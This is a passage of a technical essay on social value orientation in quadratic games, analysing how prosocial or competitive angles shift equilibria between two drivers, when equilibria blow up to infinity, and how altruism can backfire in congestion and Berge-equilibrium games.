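| 0°, 45° | 0.64 | −0.79 | 1.43 | −1.84 | −1.22 |
| 45°, 45° | 0.83 | −0.83 | 1.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| −45°, 45° | 0.50 | −0.75 | 1.25 | −1.56 | −0.94 |
| −45°, −45° | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Two prosocial players each do better than two selfish ones, and their gap of 1.67 minimises the joint cost. When only player 2 is prosocial, player 2 does worse, with a cost of −1.22 instead of −1.41. Player 1 gains more than player 2 loses and does even better than if both were prosocial, so the choice of angle also involves the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma.

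The gap depends only on the sum of the two tangents. A competitive and a prosocial player stand 1.25 apart, the same distance as two selfish players, although the prosocial player has done all the moving. An observer who measures only the gap between two vehicles therefore cannot distinguish these cases.

The last row looks odd at first, because two players who want to beat each other both stand exactly where they would if the road were empty. A player at −45° minimises J₁ − J₂, the difference between the two costs. Both costs contain the same distance term, so it cancels, and what remains is

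½q(u₁ − r₁)² − ½q(u₂ − r₂)²

Player 1 controls only the first of these terms and minimises it by standing on the target. Extra distance would help both players equally, so it wouldn't change the lead, which is all a competitive player cares about. The competitive player therefore forgoes the extra distance and drives as if alone. Both players end with a cost of −1.00, which is worse than the result for two selfish players.

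A player with an angle below −45° moves towards the other. If player 1 is at −60° and player 2 is selfish, player 1 stands at 0.42, inside the target, and player 2 backs away to −0.60. Crowding raises player 1's own cost, but it raises player 2's more. At −90°, player 1 would try to stand exactly where player 2 is. On a road this is deliberate ramming, and it happens because player 1's cost has no separate term for its own safety once cos θ₁ reaches zero.

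The turning point is at −45° only when both players have the same p. If player 2 valued distance twice as much as player 1, player 1's interest in distance would cancel out at tan θ₁ = −½, or about −27°.

### Equal weight on what?

An angle of 45° gives the two costs equal weight only if they are on comparable scales. Suppose player 1 is prosocial and player 2 is selfish, which gives a gap of 1.43. Doubling player 2's cost does not change player 2's behaviour, because the minimum stays in the same place. But player 1, still at 45°, now gives that cost twice the weight, and the gap grows to 1.67. Restoring the original behaviour would require lowering player 1's angle to 27°.

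A selfish player's behavior cannot show which scale is right. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison and have argued about it for nearly a century. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) write in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that every model of altruism relies on such a comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Their representation theorems leave the zero point and unit of each person's value function open, and an orientation angle is meaningless until someone fixes the unit.

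In laboratory experiments, both people's outcomes are in dollars, so they seem directly comparable, though a dollar may matter more to one person than to the other. A driving model has no common unit like this, so it has to weigh delay, braking and closeness against each other for each driver, and then weigh one driver's total against the other's. Giving both drivers the same cost function, as the two-position game does, is a reasonable default, but it assumes that a ten-second delay matters as much to someone going shopping as to someone driving to hospital.

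Angles computed directly from motion have the same weakness. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, the reward to the other agent is an exponential function of a quantity taken from the agents' motion, with a scaling constant α in the exponent. The agent's own reward also includes how far its speed differs from the human average. Changing α or the speed term would generally change the angle assigned to the same movements. These angles can be compared within one study, but 30° in one study need not mean the same as 30° in another, or as a slider score of 30°.

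The product of the two players' effective weights, w₁w₂, does not change with the units of the costs. Doubling J₂ doubles the effective weight w₁ that player 1 puts on it, but halves the effective weight w₂ that player 2 puts on J₁ relative to J₂. For example, two players who are both at 45° in one set of units are at 63° and 27° in another, and the product is 1 in both cases.

### Caring about the other's happiness

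So far player 1 has cared about J₂, which covers only player 2's own cost. But people who care about someone often care about that person's overall satisfaction, including the part that comes from caring about others. Simon and colleagues give the example of a couple at dinner, where one person's enjoyment of the meal pleases the other, which pleases the first, and so on without end. Some decision analysts avoid this regress by modeling people as caring only about each other's own outcomes, since anything else seems to count the same enjoyment twice.

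The regress turns out to be harmless if the concern is not too strong. Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' whole costs, with

V₁ = J₁ + w₁V₂ and V₂ = J₂ + w₂V₁

Substituting the second equation into the first and collecting terms gives

V₁ = (J₁ + w₁J₂) / (1 − w₁w₂)

If w₁w₂ is below 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so player 1 minimises J₁ + w₁J₂, as before. With both weights at 0.5, for example, a change of 1 in J₁ comes back to player 1 as a further 0.25, then 0.0625, and so on, for a total of 1.33. The term w₁J₂ is multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between the two terms doesn't change.

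The other player's concern for player 1 affects the size of V₁, which is how strongly player 1 feels about the outcome, but not which outcome player 1 prefers. An online discussion, *Taking into account another's preferences*, contains the same calculation, followed by the objection that the best choice should depend on how much the other person cares in return.

When the product of the weights exceeds 1, the formula produces nonsense. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss an example by the economist David Pearce in which both weights are 2. In terms of costs, V₁ comes out as −(J₁ + 2J₂)/3, so two people who care deeply about each other would both be happiest when their costs are as high as possible. This solution should not be taken seriously, because the echo never dies out. A rise of 1 in J₁ adds 2 to V₂, which adds 4 to V₁, and the effects keep growing. Heifetz, Minelli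 and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, use the condition w₁w₂ < 1 for two people and note that the echo dies out only if the product is also above −1. Weights of 2 and −1 meet the first condition but not the second. For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when mutual concern of this kind determines everyone's preferences uniquely.

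For positive angles, w₁w₂ < 1 means that θ₁ and θ₂ add up to less than 90°. Two prosocial players, whose weights both equal 1, are exactly at this limit. In their case, V₁ = J₁ + V₂ and V₂ = J₂ + V₁ can both hold only if J₁ + J₂ is zero. Two prosocial players can therefore give each other's costs the same weight as their own, but they cannot give that weight to each other's whole satisfaction. This is one reason to define the game by reweighting the original costs, as Calderone and Oishi do.

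The equivalence also depends on how the weights are written. It holds when each player's own cost enters V with weight 1. Simon and colleagues instead make the weights add up to 1. A player who puts ½ on their own outcome and ½ on the whole satisfaction of an equally considerate partner ends up weighting the two players' outcomes ⅔ and ⅓, because the partner's satisfaction puts half its weight on the player's satisfaction. This gives an angle of 27° rather than 45°. Cosine and sine weights have a similar effect. Two players who each put cos 45° on their own cost and sin 45° on the other's whole cost behave like players at 35°.

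Powers and colleagues examine another way for players to take each other's concern into account: applying the weights to the payoffs, then applying the same weights to the result, and so on. Two players at 30° would act like players at 41° after the second round and 44° after the third, approaching 45°. Two pure altruists would each adopt the other's payoff in the first round and get their own back in the second, which would make them selfish. Powers and colleagues conclude that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it, but that conclusion depends on counting rounds. Solving for V₁ and V₂ together, as above, avoids having to decide how many rounds real people go through.

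### Why the equilibrium can still be inefficient

Ray and Vohra prove that every Nash equilibrium is efficient in what they call a game of love and hate, whether the players love each other, hate each other or feel some mixture of the two. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem seems to suggest that mutual concern, if it reduces to simple weights, also removes the waste seen in the prisoner's dilemma.

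The theorem applies only if each player's payoff depends on that player's own action and the others' payoffs, so that the others' actions matter only through those payoffs. Ray and Vohra also require that each player's payoff be continuous in the others' payoffs, that every combination of actions lead to exactly one set of payoffs, and that payoffs be bounded. Heifetz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for smooth payoffs without requiring boundedness, provided that the players' feelings for each other do not reinforce one another, which for two players means w₁w₂ < 1.

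A simple case shows why such games are efficient. Suppose J₁ depends only on u₁ and J₂ only on u₂. Player 1 minimises J₁ + w₁J₂ but cannot affect J₂, so this means minimising J₁. Lowering J₁ is also the only way player 1 can help player 2, if player 2 cares about J₁. The same holds for player 2, so at equilibrium neither player can do anything more for the other. In the two-position game, this is the case p = 0, where the gap is 1 at every pair of angles below 90°.

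In traffic, by contrast, a driver minds another car being close however the other driver feels about it. In the two-position game, u₂ enters J₁ directly through the distance term, and the selfish equilibrium is inefficient because each player has a cost of −1.41 when both could have −1.67. Ray and Vohra make the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where a prisoner's sentence depends on what the other prisoner does, not on how that prisoner feels about it. One can write the prisoner's dilemma in the mathematical form of a game of love and hate, but only by violating one of the theorem's other conditions.

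Direct dependence can also be harder to see. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who share a fixed quantity of a good and whose enjoyment of it grows with the logarithm of their share. If one person holds 80% of the good and weighs the other's happiness at 0.5, both would be happier if some of it went to the other person, but they miss out on this gain if the good cannot change hands. The two care only about each other's happiness, but what one has limits what the other can have, as with space at a junction.

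In the two-position game, each reweighted cost still depends directly on both positions, so giving the players angles does not make it a game of love and hate. With positive angles, its equilibria are efficient only when w₁w₂ = 1, which means θ₁ and θ₂ add up to 90°. At 30° and 60°, for instance, J₁ + w₁J₂ is a multiple of J₂ + w₂J₁, so both players are minimising the same thing. When the angles add up to less than 90°, the players pass up some worthwhile favours to each other.

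When the two players' orientation angles add up to more than 90°, the players move too far from their targets for each other's sake. Two players at 60° stand 2.20 apart, and each has a cost of −1.23, which is worse than the −1.41 of two selfish players. The extra distance between them benefits each player less than being further from the target hurts. At about 76° each, still below the cut-off, the distance between them becomes infinite.

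## Which equilibria are possible, and when they run off to infinity

The infinite gap at about 76° is a blow-up, a pair of angles at which the SVO equilibrium runs off to infinity. With p = 2, a blow-up requires both players to give the other's cost four times the weight of their own, which few people do. With p = 6, it happens at 33.7°, where each player still cares more about their own cost. Calderone and Oishi look for blow-ups in quadratic games in general by following the equilibrium along paths through the possible angles.

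### Paths from corner to corner

If both angles lie between 0° and 90°, the possible pairs fill a square. At the corner where both angles are 0°, the equilibrium is the selfish one. When both are 90°, each player minimises only the other's cost, which gives what Calderone and Oishi call the altruistic Nash equilibrium. If player 1 is at 0° and player 2 at 90°, both minimise J₁ and end up at player 1's optimum. If the angles are swapped, they end up at player 2's optimum.

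One family of paths runs from the selfish equilibrium to the altruistic one. On each path, both tangents grow in a fixed ratio:

tan θ₁ = t cos φ and tan θ₂ = t sin φ

Here φ picks out the path (at φ = 45° the two players have equal angles), and t is the distance travelled along it. The equilibrium is

u(t) = u_selfish + G(t) · (u_altruistic − u_selfish)

where G(t) is a matrix. To see what it does, one splits the difference between the two end points into components along certain directions. These are eigenvectors of the matrix MH⁻¹N⁻¹, in which M holds the coefficients of the selfish players' equations, N holds those of the altruistic players' equations, and H contains cos φ and sin φ. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, and along it the equilibrium has covered a fraction t / (t + λ) of the distance. The table shows this fraction for two values of λ.

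| t | λ = 2 | λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 1.9 | 0.49 | −19 |
| 2.1 | 0.51 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.11 |

If λ is positive, the equilibrium moves steadily from one end to the other. If λ is negative, it first moves away from the other end, reaches infinity at t = −λ, and comes back from the opposite side. Calderone has put a two-dimensional example of this online. Only real negative eigenvalues send the equilibrium to infinity, because t + λ is never zero when λ is complex.

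A path has one eigenvalue for each number in the two players' actions, and it can have at most that many blow-ups. Blow-ups are therefore isolated points on any one path, but those on neighbouring paths join into curves across the square of angles. Calderone and Oishi warn that people trying out different levels of cooperation could reach a blow-up by accident.

The other family of paths runs from player 1's optimum to player 2's. Player 1 becomes more considerate along the way as player 2 becomes less so:

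tan θ₁ = t cos ψ and cot θ₂ = t sin ψ

The product of the two tangents, w₁w₂, is constant along each of these paths. The equilibrium formula has the same form as before, with the two optima as end points and the eigenvalues of M₁H⁻¹M₂⁻¹ replacing the earlier ones.

At ψ = 45° the product is 1, so the two angles add up to 90° and both players minimise the same mixture of J₁ and J₂. Calderone and Oishi prove that all the eigenvalues on this path are positive if both costs are strictly convex, meaning that each cost curves upwards however the two actions change together. This is as expected, because any mixture of two such costs has exactly one minimum. Without convexity, the eigenvalues on this path need not be positive, because for suitable M₁ and M₂ the product M₁M₂⁻¹ can be any matrix, with any eigenvalues.

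When the eigenvalues on a path are positive, the path lies inside both of two ellipses. Each ellipse is centred on one end of the path and passes through the other. The eigenvectors determine the shapes of the ellipses, so these differ from path to path. Every pair of angles lies on one path from each family, so if both paths have positive eigenvalues, the equilibrium must lie where all four ellipses overlap. The fractions in the table imply a tighter bound, since each component of the path stays between its starting and final values.

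If each action is a single number and no blow-up occurs, every SVO equilibrium lies within the quadrilateral formed by the four corner equilibria. Player 1's equation is then a straight line in the plane of the two actions, and changing θ₂ alone moves the equilibrium along this line. Each equilibrium therefore lies on a segment that joins two sides of the quadrilateral.

The paths can bend when a player's action has more than one component. Calderone and Oishi give an example in which player 1 chooses two numbers and player 2 chooses one. Changing θ₁ alone moves the equilibrium along a curve, because its components change at different rates. The equilibria form a curved surface that leaves the region between the corners. An engineer who has computed the four extreme cases therefore can't assume that players with moderate angles will choose actions in between.

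### A test for one-dimensional actions

When each action is a single number, finding the blow-ups takes only school algebra. Two linear equations in two unknowns have exactly one solution unless their determinant is zero. Each unknown equals some number divided by the determinant, so the solution usually grows without limit as the determinant approaches zero. Dividing the two equations of the SVO equilibrium by cos θ₁ and cos θ₂ gives the determinant

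(A₁ + tan θ₁ · D₂)(A₂ + tan θ₂ · D₁) − (B₁ + tan θ₁ · B₂)(B₂ + tan θ₂ · B₁)

Multiplying this out, collecting terms and setting the result to zero gives the condition for a blow-up:

det M + tan θ₁ · det M₂ + tan θ₂ · det M₁ + tan θ₁ · tan θ₂ · det N = 0

The four determinants are

det M = A₁A₂ − B₁B₂

det N = D₁D₂ − B₁B₂

det M₁ = A₁D₁ − B₁²

det M₂ = A₂D₂ − B₂²

When the determinant is zero, there is no equilibrium unless the numerators above it are also zero, in which case there is a line of equilibria. In the two-position game, this happens when both players have the same target.

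Calderone and Oishi use a small example to show that an equilibrium can run off to infinity even when both costs are strictly convex. Player 1 most prefers the action pair (0.2, 1.0), and player 2 most prefers (1.0, 0.2). M₁ has rows (1.2, −1) and (−1, 1). M₂ is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.2), rotated by an angle γ. Rotation does not change a determinant, so det M₁ and det M₂ are both 0.2 for every γ. The other two determinants depend on γ.

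| γ | det M | det N | Blow-up when θ₁ = θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7π/16 | 0.71 | −0.15 | 75.4° |
| π/2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| 9π/16 | −0.14 | 0.69 | 13.5° |

Calderone and Oishi report blow-ups in all three cases in their figure caption, but at γ = π/2 this must be a mistake. The rotation then turns M₂ into M₁, all four determinants equal 0.2, and the test expression is 0.2(1 + tan θ₁)(1 + tan θ₂), which is positive at every pair of angles from 0° up to 90°. The equilibrium does move a long way, from about (−7.8, −8.6) for two selfish players to (9.0, 9.8) for two altruists, which could easily look like a blow-up on a plot. No blow-ups occur for any γ between about 84° and 96°.

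At γ = 9π/16 the blow-up comes at a very ordinary angle. The next table follows the equilibrium past it.

| Angle of each player | Player 1's action | Player 2's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| 10° | 26 | 33 |
| 15° | −49 | −63 |
| 45° | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The prosocial equilibrium is close to what both players want, while the selfish one, at (9.1, 11.7), is far from it. When both players are selfish and player 2 raises their action by 1, player 1's best response rises by 0.83, and player 2's best response to that rises by 1.18. Their reactions grow by 18% each round, so selfish players who kept responding to each other would never settle at the equilibrium. Increasing the players' concern for each other at first makes this instability worse and eventually removes it.

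### When convex costs are safe

The test also implies a result that Calderone and Oishi have not published. If each action is a single number, both costs are strictly convex and det M is positive, there is no blow-up at any pair of angles that adds up to 90° or less, which includes every pair with both angles from 0° to 45°.

To prove this, hold θ₁ fixed at some angle above 0°. The test expression is then a straight-line function of tan θ₂, so it is enough to check both ends of the range. At θ₂ = 0° it equals det M + tan θ₁ · det M₂, and both terms are positive. At θ₂ = 90° − θ₁, both players minimise multiples of the same cost, J₁ + tan θ₁ · J₂, and the expression equals

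tan θ₂ · det(M₁ + tan θ₁ · M₂)

This is positive because the sum of two strictly convex costs is strictly convex. A straight line that is positive at both ends is positive in between. If θ₁ is 0°, the expression reduces to det M + tan θ₂ · det M₁, which is positive at every θ₂ below 90°.

If det M is negative instead, a blow-up must occur as the players go from both selfish to both prosocial, because the expression starts negative and passes through zero to reach det(M₁ + M₂), which is positive. This explains the blow-up at 13.5° in the example. By the same reasoning, a negative det N forces a blow-up somewhere between 45° and 90° each, as at γ = 7π/16. If det M and det N are both positive, every term in the test is positive, and no pair of angles below 90° causes a blow-up.

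For strictly convex costs, then, an engineer who expects angles up to 45° needs only the sign of det M. If both players follow each other's movements, or both move away, det M is positive when the selfish players' reactions to each other die out and negative when they keep growing. If one follows and the other moves away, det M is always positive. D does not appear in det M, so the engineer can determine the sign from selfish behaviour alone, but still needs D to confirm that the costs are convex.

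The proof does not extend to longer actions, because the determinant is then no longer affine in each tangent. It also does not cover non-convex costs, and a preference for distance usually makes a cost non-convex.

### Two considerate players who want distance

In the two-position game with q = 20 and p = 6, A is 14, B is 6 and D is −6. This gives det M = 160, det M₁ = det M₂ = −120 and det N = 0. The test becomes

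160 − 120(tan θ₁ + tan θ₂) = 0

so blow-ups lie where the two tangents add up to 4/3. For equal angles this is tan θ = 2/3, or 33.7° each. If one player is selfish, the other can go up to 53.1°. Both figures are below the 66.8° at which a player stops having a best response, so each player's own problem looks perfectly normal.

Because det N is zero, N has no inverse and the path to the altruistic equilibrium has no definite end point. Calderone and Oishi avoid this problem in their crossing-paths simulation by giving each agent a small additional weight of 0.1 on the other's tracking error. The simulation also has blow-ups.

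Here is what happens as two equally considerate players raise their angles together:

| Angle of each player | Gap | Each player's original cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.5 | −13 |
| 20° | 5.5 | −40 |
| 30° | 18.7 | −265 |
| 35° | −49.7 | −984 |
| 45° | −5.0 | 15 |
| 60° | −1.6 | 9 |

A negative gap means the players have swapped sides, so each is beyond the other's target. The players are more than ten times as far apart as their targets are at every angle between 26.6° and 39.8°.

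This happens because a prosocial player counts distance twice, once for itself and once for the other player. When two prosocial players each move half a unit apart, the gap widens by one unit and the pull toward each player's target grows by 10, which is half of q. The push for more distance grows by 12, with 6 from the player's own wish and 6 from the other's. Since the push grows faster than the pull, the players keep moving apart. For selfish players the push grows by only 6, so they stop at a finite distance. At 33.7°, the push grows by 6 × (1 + 2/3) = 10, exactly as fast as the pull.

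Counting both wishes is not an error, since both players really do have them. A planner who controlled both vehicles and wanted the lowest joint cost would count them too, and would run into the same problem. With the midpoint between the players held at zero, the joint cost as a function of the gap g is

J₁ + J₂ = 5(g − 1)² − 6g² = −g² − 10g + 5

This joint cost has no minimum because it keeps falling as the players move apart. According to the formula, the best outcome for both is therefore to be infinitely far from each other. In general, the joint cost has a minimum only if q is larger than 4p. With q = 20, a weight of p = 6 is too large and p = 2 is small enough.

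The formula reaches its maximum at g = −5, which is where two prosocial players end up in the table. This is the worst possible gap, even though each player is trying to do the best for both. Neither can lower the joint cost by moving alone, because each is at the minimum along their own direction, but they could lower it by both moving at once, either closer together or further apart.

With one-dimensional actions, a missing minimum always has this effect when det M is positive. If the joint cost has no minimum but each prosocial player still has a best response, det(M₁ + M₂) cannot be positive, so the test expression must reach zero somewhere between both players at 0° and both at 45°. Checking that the joint cost has a minimum is therefore a useful precaution, but the equilibrium can still run off to infinity in a game that passes this check, as in the example with γ = 9π/16.

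### Is the angle at fault, or the cost?

The reward for distance in the two-position game is unrealistic because it never levels off. To test whether this or the angle causes the blow-up, one can keep the angles and change each player's distance term to p · exp(−g²/2), which has the same curvature as the parabola where the two positions coincide but approaches zero as the gap g grows. With q = 20 and p = 6, two selfish players now stand 1.33 apart, two prosocial players 1.56, and two players at 80° about 2.03. The positions stay finite at every angle below 90°, because the pull of the target keeps growing with distance while the push for more distance dies away.

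For vehicles keeping clear of each other, this suggests that the defect comes from the cost rather than the angle. The defect becomes visible sooner with considerate players, but it also exists for selfish players with p = 10, as the formula for the selfish gap showed.

In the strictly convex example, by contrast, neither cost rewards distance, and the joint cost has a minimum. At γ = 9π/16, the problem begins with selfish players who overreact to each other. At γ = 7π/16, the selfish game is well behaved and the blow-up occurs only when the players' angles add up to more than 90°, so it is reasonable to attribute it to their orientation. People with such angles are rare, though, and an engineer can avoid giving one to a machine.

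It is unknown how often blow-ups would occur in realistic models. Calderone and Oishi write that their results suggest blow-ups happen "quite often in practice", but their evidence is a few constructed examples and one simulation with quadratic rewards for distance. It is therefore sensible to test a cost function for blow-ups before using it.

Even if the parabola is replaced with another smooth cost, methods like Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' repeatedly approximate that cost with a quadratic one. A penalty for closeness curves downwards when the players are near each other, so the quadratic game that the program solves at an intermediate step can be close to a blow-up even though the original game has none. The program would then compute a very large change of plan, which is one more reason for it to take small steps.

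Another remedy is to limit the actions, for example by ending the road at 2 and −2. A player whose cost curves upwards always has a best response within such limits, so by a standard theorem the game has an equilibrium. With p = 6, the players reach the edges of the road when both angles are 14°. At larger angles, including those beyond the former blow-up, in equilibrium they drive along opposite edges.

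This answer is finite but hardly sensible, because it now depends on the width of the road and not on the players' angles and targets. An engineer who saw only the result might mistake it for extreme caution. Limits can also create extra equilibria. If the road ends at 3 and −3, two prosocial players have three equilibria. They can each be at the edge on their own side, each at the edge on the other's side, or at the swapped positions 2.5 from the centre.

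Engineers have had to impose limits in wireless networks for a similar reason. *Stable Nash equilibria of medium access games under symmetric, socially altruistic behavior* (Kesidis, Jin and colleagues, 2010) studies two users who share a radio channel. Each transmits with some probability, and a message gets through only if the other user is silent. Selfish users can get stuck transmitting all the time, and purely altruistic users can get stuck staying silent to leave the channel free. Nothing gets through in either case, so Kesidis and colleagues keep both probabilities between a small minimum and a maximum.

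### Other ways altruism can make things worse

Economists and computer scientists have found several other games in which concern for others backfires. The result closest to the prosocial players' gap of −5 is in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024). In a large population where everyone chooses between two actions, and altruists choose whichever raises the average payoff, they prove that altruists can make the population worse off only if the average payoff is a convex function of the share of people who cooperate. A convex function can have its lowest point in the middle, and altruists can settle there because one more or one fewer cooperator doesn't change the average payoff.

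In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and a lone defector 22. If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and gets 20. If at least 47% of people are altruists, the population can settle at 47% cooperating, with an average payoff of 16, which is 20% less than if everyone were selfish. If everyone were an altruist, the average could be as high as 21. The equilibrium at 47% is fragile, because if slightly more people cooperated, each further cooperator would raise the average and all the altruists would want to cooperate. The gap of −5 is just as fragile, since any small move by one player leads to larger moves in response.

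#### When only some drivers are altruists

An altruistic driver's sacrifice can also be wasted if selfish drivers take up the space it frees. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) analyses drivers choosing routes through a road network. Selfish drivers compare routes by travel time, while altruistic drivers add the delay they cause to everyone else on the route.

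The effect appears in a network where crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes if half of the drivers use it and 20 minutes if all of them do. Half of the drivers can take a 10-minute side road instead, while the other half's only alternative is a detour of just under 20 minutes. If everyone is selfish, the first group takes the side road, the second group takes the bridge, and every trip takes 10 minutes.

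Now suppose that the drivers in the second group are altruists. Each of them reckons that using the bridge would take 10 minutes of their own time and add a total of 10 minutes to other people's trips, so they take the detour. The selfish drivers then move from the side road to the bridge until crossing it again takes 10 minutes. They save no time, the altruists lose almost 10 minutes each, and the average trip goes from 10 minutes to nearly 15.

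This increase of a half is the largest possible when delays grow linearly with traffic, at least in networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. Brown proves that the worst case occurs when half of the traffic is altruistic, and that the harm disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or one. Complete selfishness can raise total travel time by at most a third above the minimum in networks with linear delays. Partial altruism can do more harm when delays rise more steeply.

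The example depends on the two groups having different routes available. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that if every driver can use every route in such a network, adding altruists never increases total travel time. In the example, the altruists could then use the side road instead of the detour. These results concern route choice among very many drivers rather than two cars at a crossing, but they show that the harm from altruism depends on who can respond to it.

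#### When altruism adds bad equilibria

A quadratic game usually has one equilibrium, but in games with several equilibria, altruism can add worse ones. According to *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), altruistic preferences can create coordination problems where selfish players have none. Even without these problems, players who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can end up with lower total welfare than selfish players.

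*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* measures the effect of altruism in congestion games with a finite number of players and linear delays. If all players put the same weight α on the social cost, the social cost of the worst equilibrium can be up to (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the minimum. This ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for players who minimise the total. The paper's explanation is that changing route affects many other people, so an altruist has more reasons to stay put and a bad arrangement can last. The best equilibrium improves as α goes from 0 to 1, with the upper bound on its ratio falling from 2 to 1. In a simpler version, where each player picks a single resource from the same list, altruism improves even the worst pure equilibrium.

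Altruism can also remove guarantees that hold when all players are selfish. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) finds that adding altruists to a congestion game can change whether it has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and whether players who keep adjusting their choices will reach one.

#### When everyone serves the other

The corner of the square where both angles are 90° corresponds to an older idea in game theory, the Berge equilibrium. In a two-player game, this means each player picks the action that is best for the other. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a formal version of mutual support among players with an altruistic social value orientation.

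This solves the prisoner's dilemma, because each prisoner stays quiet for the other's sake. But *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare* shows that the same rule does harm in the dual game, where the two prisoners' sentences are swapped in every outcome. Confessing now adds two years to a prisoner's own sentence and takes one year off the other's. Selfish prisoners therefore stay quiet and serve one year each, while perfect altruists confess and serve two years each. A prisoner makes this trade only at an angle above 63°, so the problem is too much concern for the other, as it is for the two players at 60° who stand too far apart when p = 2.

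*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) compares which social goals an institution can bring about when altruistic people play Berge equilibria and when selfish people play Nash equilibria. Every goal that is achievable with altruists is also achievable with selfish people, but some goals are achievable only with selfish people. The paper calls this loss the "altruism tax". Rules often work by giving people a personal reason to behave in a certain way, and such reasons don't influence someone who ignores their own outcome.

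*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruists can have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish someone who betrays them. Others can exploit this reluctance, and family members who expect to be exploited may act in ways that leave everyone worse off, including the exploiter. A one-shot quadratic game doesn't capture this effect because neither player can threaten to respond to what the other has done.

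## From single choices to trajectories

A driver at a junction makes a series of small choices. The theory of blow-ups applies unchanged to open-loop play, where both players commit to their whole sequence of choices at the start. Much less is known about feedback play, where they respond to each other along the way.

### Stacking the steps

Suppose the shared state x changes at each step according to

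xₖ₊₁ = Fxₖ + G₁u₁,ₖ + G₂u₂,ₖ

Player i's cost adds up two quadratic penalties over the K steps, one with weights Qᵢ for distance from a desired state and one with weights Rᵢ for effort. The state after two steps depends on the state after one, which depends on the first actions. Substituting each equation into the next leaves only the starting state and the actions:

x = x̂ + S₁u₁ + S₂u₂

Here x lists the states at all K steps, uᵢ lists all of player i's actions, and x̂ is the course the state would take if neither player acted. The matrix Sᵢ holds the effect of each of player i's actions on every later state. Putting this into the costs gives the blocks of an ordinary quadratic game, as Calderone and Oishi show:

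Aᵢ = Rᵢ + SᵢᵀQᵢSᵢ

Bᵢ = S₋ᵢᵀQᵢSᵢ

Dᵢ = S₋ᵢᵀQᵢS₋ᵢ

where Qᵢ and Rᵢ now repeat once per step. The effort weights appear only in A, so a considerate player in an open-loop game ignores the other's effort. The other has already committed to a sequence, and nothing the player does can make it more or less tiring.

The two-position game can be played over two steps. Each player starts on the target, moves by u₀ and then by u₁, and pays the usual costs for the position reached after each move, plus ½ρu² for the effort of each move. The first move changes both later positions and the second changes only the last one, so for each player

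S = [1 0; 1 1] and SᵀS = [2 1; 1 1]

with rows separated by semicolons. With q = 20, p = 6 and ρ = 1, the blocks are

A = ρI + (q − p)SᵀS = [29 14; 14 15]

B = pSᵀS = [12 6; 6 6]

D = −pSᵀS = [−12 −6; −6 −6]

When the players have equal angles, the two-step game has blow-ups at 34.9° and 41.5°, while the single-step game had only one, at 33.7°. Near 34.9°, the players make two huge moves in the same direction. Near 41.5°, they make one huge move and then an even larger one in the opposite direction.

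### Two agents on crossing paths

Calderone and Oishi's simulation has 50 steps of 0.04 time units each. One agent wants to go from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, −1) to (0, 1), both in a straight line at constant speed. Each agent controls its velocity in two dimensions, so it chooses 100 numbers. The weights are the same as in the two-position game with p = 6, except that the tracking weight rises from 20 to 30 for the last few steps to make the agents arrive. Effort has a weight of 1.

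Below the 67.5° limit for a best response, most paths from the selfish to the altruistic equilibrium contain two blow-ups. When both agents have the same angle, the eigenvalues −1.1 and −2.2 cause the blow-ups, which occur where tan θ is 1.1 and 2.2 times cos 45°, at about 38° and 57°. Two prosocial agents, at 45°, lie between these two angles.

At 22.5° the trajectories are still close to the selfish ones, but near the blow-ups they become erratic. The agents swing back and forth faster at the second blow-up than at the first. Calderone and Oishi report this as an empirical pattern and leave the explanation to future work. They also suspect that blow-ups divide the square of angles into regions with qualitatively different trajectories.

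### Why the faster swings come at larger angles

A simplified version of the simulation explains the pattern. If the weights stay constant over time, SᵀS contains everything that links one step to another, and its eigenvectors split the game into independent modes. Each mode is a pattern of movement over the whole run, and each behaves like a small game with one number per player. If the mode's eigenvalue is λ, the blocks of that small game are

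A = ρ + (q − p)λ, B = pλ, D = −pλ

For two players with the same angle, the test for one-dimensional actions then gives a blow-up at

tan θ = (q + ρ/λ) / (2p) − 1

The eigenvalue λ measures how much displacement a unit of effort produces in that pattern, so ρ/λ is the effort penalty per unit of displacement, which adds to the pull of the target. A slow drift apart takes little effort, so a small amount of mutual concern is enough to overcome the pull. Swinging back and forth requires high speeds, which makes ρ/λ large and moves the blow-up to a larger angle.

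For 50 steps of 0.04 and a constant tracking weight of 20, the first four modes are:

| How the gap departs from its usual course | ρ/λ | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts one way | 0.6 | 35.6° |
| Out, then across to the other side | 5.4 | 48.2° |
| Out, across and back | 15.1 | 62.5° |
| Out, across, back and across again | 29.5 | 72.3° |

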